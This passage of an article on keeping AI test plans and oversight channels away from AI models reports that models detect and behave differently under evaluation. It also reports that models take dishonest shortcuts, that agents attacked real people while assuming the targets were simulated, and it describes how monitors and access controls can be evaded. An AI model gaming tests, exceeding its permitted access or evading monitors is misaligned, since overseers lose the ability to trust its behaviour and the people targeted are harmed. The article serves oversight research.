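| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
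|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, so what people write about AI seems to influence models. Adding good examples helped far more, and doing both worked about as well as adding them alone. The advantage persisted after all four models had the same training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

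These results only weakly support hiding safety research in particular. The filter removed science fiction and news along with technical papers, so nobody can tell which of them did the harm. The added examples of bad behaviour made no difference on the textbook questions, and after assistant training the model that had read them chose the bad option less often than the model trained on ordinary text. The models were also small by the standards of 2026, and choosing the bad one of two written options is different from acting badly with real tools.

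Other safety writers worry about specific facts, such as how a test for deception works. Removing a document doesn't remove everything that implies its contents. In 2024, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues showed in *Connecting the Dots* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could infer a fact that no single training document stated. After training only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones, a model could state that the unnamed city was Paris. A capable model that had never read about a safety test might likewise guess its design from general knowledge of how people test software.

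A model can also look up facts that were removed from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data of models the same size as those in Tice and colleagues' experiment. The filtering held up well against attempts to teach the knowledge back, through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. But the models could use the facts when someone put them in the prompt, as a search tool would.

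Filtering is therefore more likely to change a model's habits than to keep a published fact from it. To change habits, a developer can add good examples without asking any author to withhold a paper. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding such examples only in the last tenth of the initial training. A safety researcher who needs a model not to know a particular fact would have to keep that fact off the open web.

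## What does this mean for people who oversee AI systems?

An AI agent with access to its developers' shared drive could find notes on how they plan to test it, even if those notes were never put on the open web. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, developers already use AI systems to speed up AI research, including agents that browse, run code and work with other agents.

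*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that draws on 25 expert interviews, describes oversight as auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. The people who do this work might want a human-only channel to plan tests without the model learning of them, to prove that an instruction came from a person, and to keep a final check under human control.

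### Planning tests in private

Suppose a team wants to test whether an agent will use a password it finds by accident. If the agent has already read the test plan, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

The team could write the plan in Decoy Font, and an agent that merely opened the file might see only the outlines. But an agent with code tools could shrink the picture to read the plan, and a later model might read the stored file without tools. Team members would also find the plan hard to search or edit.

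Access limits work much better because they don't depend on how well the agent reads. The team can keep the plan on a system where the agent has no account, name the people who may open it, and log each access. The team has to count every AI tool as a reader, including assistants that summarise email, transcribe meetings or search the company's files. It also has to keep the plan out of future training data, or a later model could learn about the test without opening the plan.

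The software that watches the agent needs the same care, because if it has to know the plan, its logs are as sensitive as the plan. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one leading AI agent to monitor another.

Access limits can be wrong. In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's cybersecurity tests used their internet access to act against real people who had nothing to do with the task, and AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most of its testing around the start of October: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of test design.

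### The endpoint problem

Encryption can't replace these limits. An encrypted messaging app scrambles a message on the sender's device and unscrambles it on the recipient's, so nobody in between can read it. But the recipient has to see the plain text, and so does any assistant that can read the recipient's screen. This is called the endpoint problem, after the devices at the two ends of a conversation.

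Microsoft Recall, a Windows feature announced in May 2024, is a good example. It takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores the pictures in a searchable database. At one every five seconds, an eight-hour working day would produce 5,760 screenshots. These would include any encrypted chats the user had open. Microsoft withdrew Recall after strong criticism and released a revised version the following year.

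jlund (2025), in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, described the response of the encrypted messaging app Signal. Microsoft had given app developers no specific setting for keeping their content out of Recall, although it excluded private browser windows by default. Signal therefore used the flag that stops people from taking screenshots of films. On Windows 11, its chat window now comes out blank in every screenshot unless the user turns the protection off. This has a cost for disabled users, because some screen readers and magnifiers may not work properly with the flag on.

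Signal's fix is an access limit. Windows withholds the picture, so it makes no difference how well a model could have read it.

The fix works only if Windows respects the flag, and only on the device where it is switched on. If eight people discuss a test and each has an independent 5% chance of leaving an assistant able to read the screen, the chance that at least one of them exposes the discussion is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. jlund also warned that AI agents with broad permissions would be a more serious threat than Recall, and asked makers of operating systems to let apps deny these agents access. Even a model running on the user's own computer can go through private files if it has the right permissions.

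Recall's future is uncertain. *Microsoft and its PC Partners Are Phasing Out the "Copilot+" Brand* (Giret, 2026) reported in September that Microsoft was dropping the brand name of the computers it had made Recall for. But Microsoft apparently plans to roll out the feature further after some changes, according to *Windows 11* (2026), a November article on the German site FinanzNachrichten.

Microsoft is also testing a more restrained alternative to Recall called Context Vault, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*. ソフトアンテナ's Japanese blog post *画面録画なしのRecall？* relays a report of a test app, code-named Project Pantheon, that would work like Recall without recording the screen. The two names may refer to the same product. An assistant that doesn't need screenshots could make Signal's screenshot-blocking flag irrelevant, and private chats would then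 be affected by whatever it collects instead. Signal's *Screen Security* help page still lists the screenshot block as the default on Windows 11.

Overseers can plan a sensitive test on separate devices that have no AI assistant, or meet in person and take notes on paper. Both are inconvenient, which is a reason to keep the secret part of the plan short.

### What a model can infer from the test

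Even if the plan stays secret, the model has to read the test itself. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes a model that began to suspect it was being tested because the question was oddly specific.

On 2 December 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure comes from a single test, as 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) explains. The written reasoning of Google's Gemini 4 Argon included a remark that the evaluators were reading its thoughts. Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognize tests, according to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

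The 96% figure measures how often the model raised the possibility of a test when it was being tested. To judge how well it can tell tests from real work, overseers would also need to know how often it raises that possibility during real tasks. Suppose half of its tasks are tests. If it also flags 90% of real tasks as possible tests, only 96/(96 + 90), or about 52%, of the tasks it flags are tests. If it flags just 10% of real tasks, the share rises to about 91%.

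Overseers also need to know whether suspecting a test changes what a model does. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 used tools that examine a model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, the automated judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The share for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave almost no indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

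A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but dishonest shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

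OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a different pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, when an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, and the gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model what the evaluation measured changed its results substantially, while telling it only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. A false description of what the evaluation measured moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

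These findings may be compatible, because peralice also told the model, in the added line, that the benchmark measured behaviour. If so, hiding a test's purpose matters more than hiding its existence. Disguising the text can't hide the purpose, because the model has to understand the task to do it, and the task may reveal what the test is for. Overseers can build tests that look more like ordinary work and, as OpenAI has begun to do, regularly compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use.

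Making models doubt what is real is also dangerous, because a model that expects most strange situations to be tests may be careless in a real one. In the July incident at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers saw similar results in models from other companies. Overseers therefore need models that behave the same way in tests and in real situations. Better secrecy can help them check this, but it won't make a model consistent.

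### Proving that an instruction came from a person

A human-only channel can't carry instructions to a model, because the model has to read them. At most, such a channel could help show where an instruction came from. For example, the system could display a code in moving dots and require the sender to type it with the instruction. But a correct code wouldn't show that the supervisor had read it.

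A digital signature gives better evidence that an instruction is genuine. The supervisor confirms each instruction on a separate device that the agent can't control. The device signs the exact wording and a serial number, which stops anyone from reusing an old approval. An ordinary program then checks the signature before the agent can act. The check must happen outside the model because a model can treat a sentence on a web page as a genuine order, especially if the sentence is attributed to its supervisor.

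A valid signature on an instruction doesn't show that the supervisor read it. If an assistant drafts every instruction and the supervisor signs without reading, the supervisor decides very little.

### Keeping the final decision with a person

Suppose an agent prepares software updates and a person has to approve each one before customers receive it. The company could put a disguised code on the approval page so that the agent can't approve its own work. This might stop today's agent, but the company would have to test the disguise again with every new model. The agent might also ask a colleague for the code.

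The company can instead give the agent an account that can't release updates. The release system then waits for a signed approval from a separate device. The agent may be able to read the approval page without being able to act on it, as long as it can't change its own permissions.

Paper is practical for rare, serious decisions. Two people could read a printed copy of the proposed action, sign it, and enter their approval on a machine that the agent can't reach. This would be far too slow for routine work, since 100 approvals at five minutes each would take more than eight hours.

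The reviewers also need an independent account of what they are approving. If the agent writes the summary they read, a mistake in it can mislead them even if the approval process is secure. They need access to the agent's actual changes and a record of its actions, which can be too long for a person to read in full.

### Why overseers also want the gap closed

Overseers increasingly use other models to monitor AI systems. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that language models commonly review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. They also report that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

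Text that people can read but models can't leaves a gap in monitoring. Peng and colleagues describe the profile photos that carried advertising past an automated reviewer as a direct blind spot in the moderation system. The gap can also cause harm when nobody intends to hide anything. If a scanned contract has a faint VOID stamp across it, a person may notice the stamp while an agent processes the contract as valid. A model monitoring the agent could miss the stamp for the same reason.

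An organisation that used this gap for private notes would rely on a fault that its own moderators and monitors need fixed. Spammers, fraudsters and dishonest employees could use the same fault. The organisation also couldn't limit the fix to its monitors. Peng and colleagues trained a small open model to read most of the disguised photos, and a moderation team could run such a model next to its main reviewer. But anyone who builds agents could train them the same way, and those agents could then read the notes too.

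Limiting access avoids most of this conflict. Monitors can examine everything that agents and outside users handle, while a few named people keep test plans on a separate system. Overseers can then improve the monitors without exposing the plans.

Some conflict remains, because automated monitors don't cover the private system and a staff member could misuse it. The organisation can keep that system small, log who opens each file, and give an independent human auditor access. People can also miss hidden meaning in text that models write, so auditors who check messages between agents will still need software to help them, even if they can read every word.
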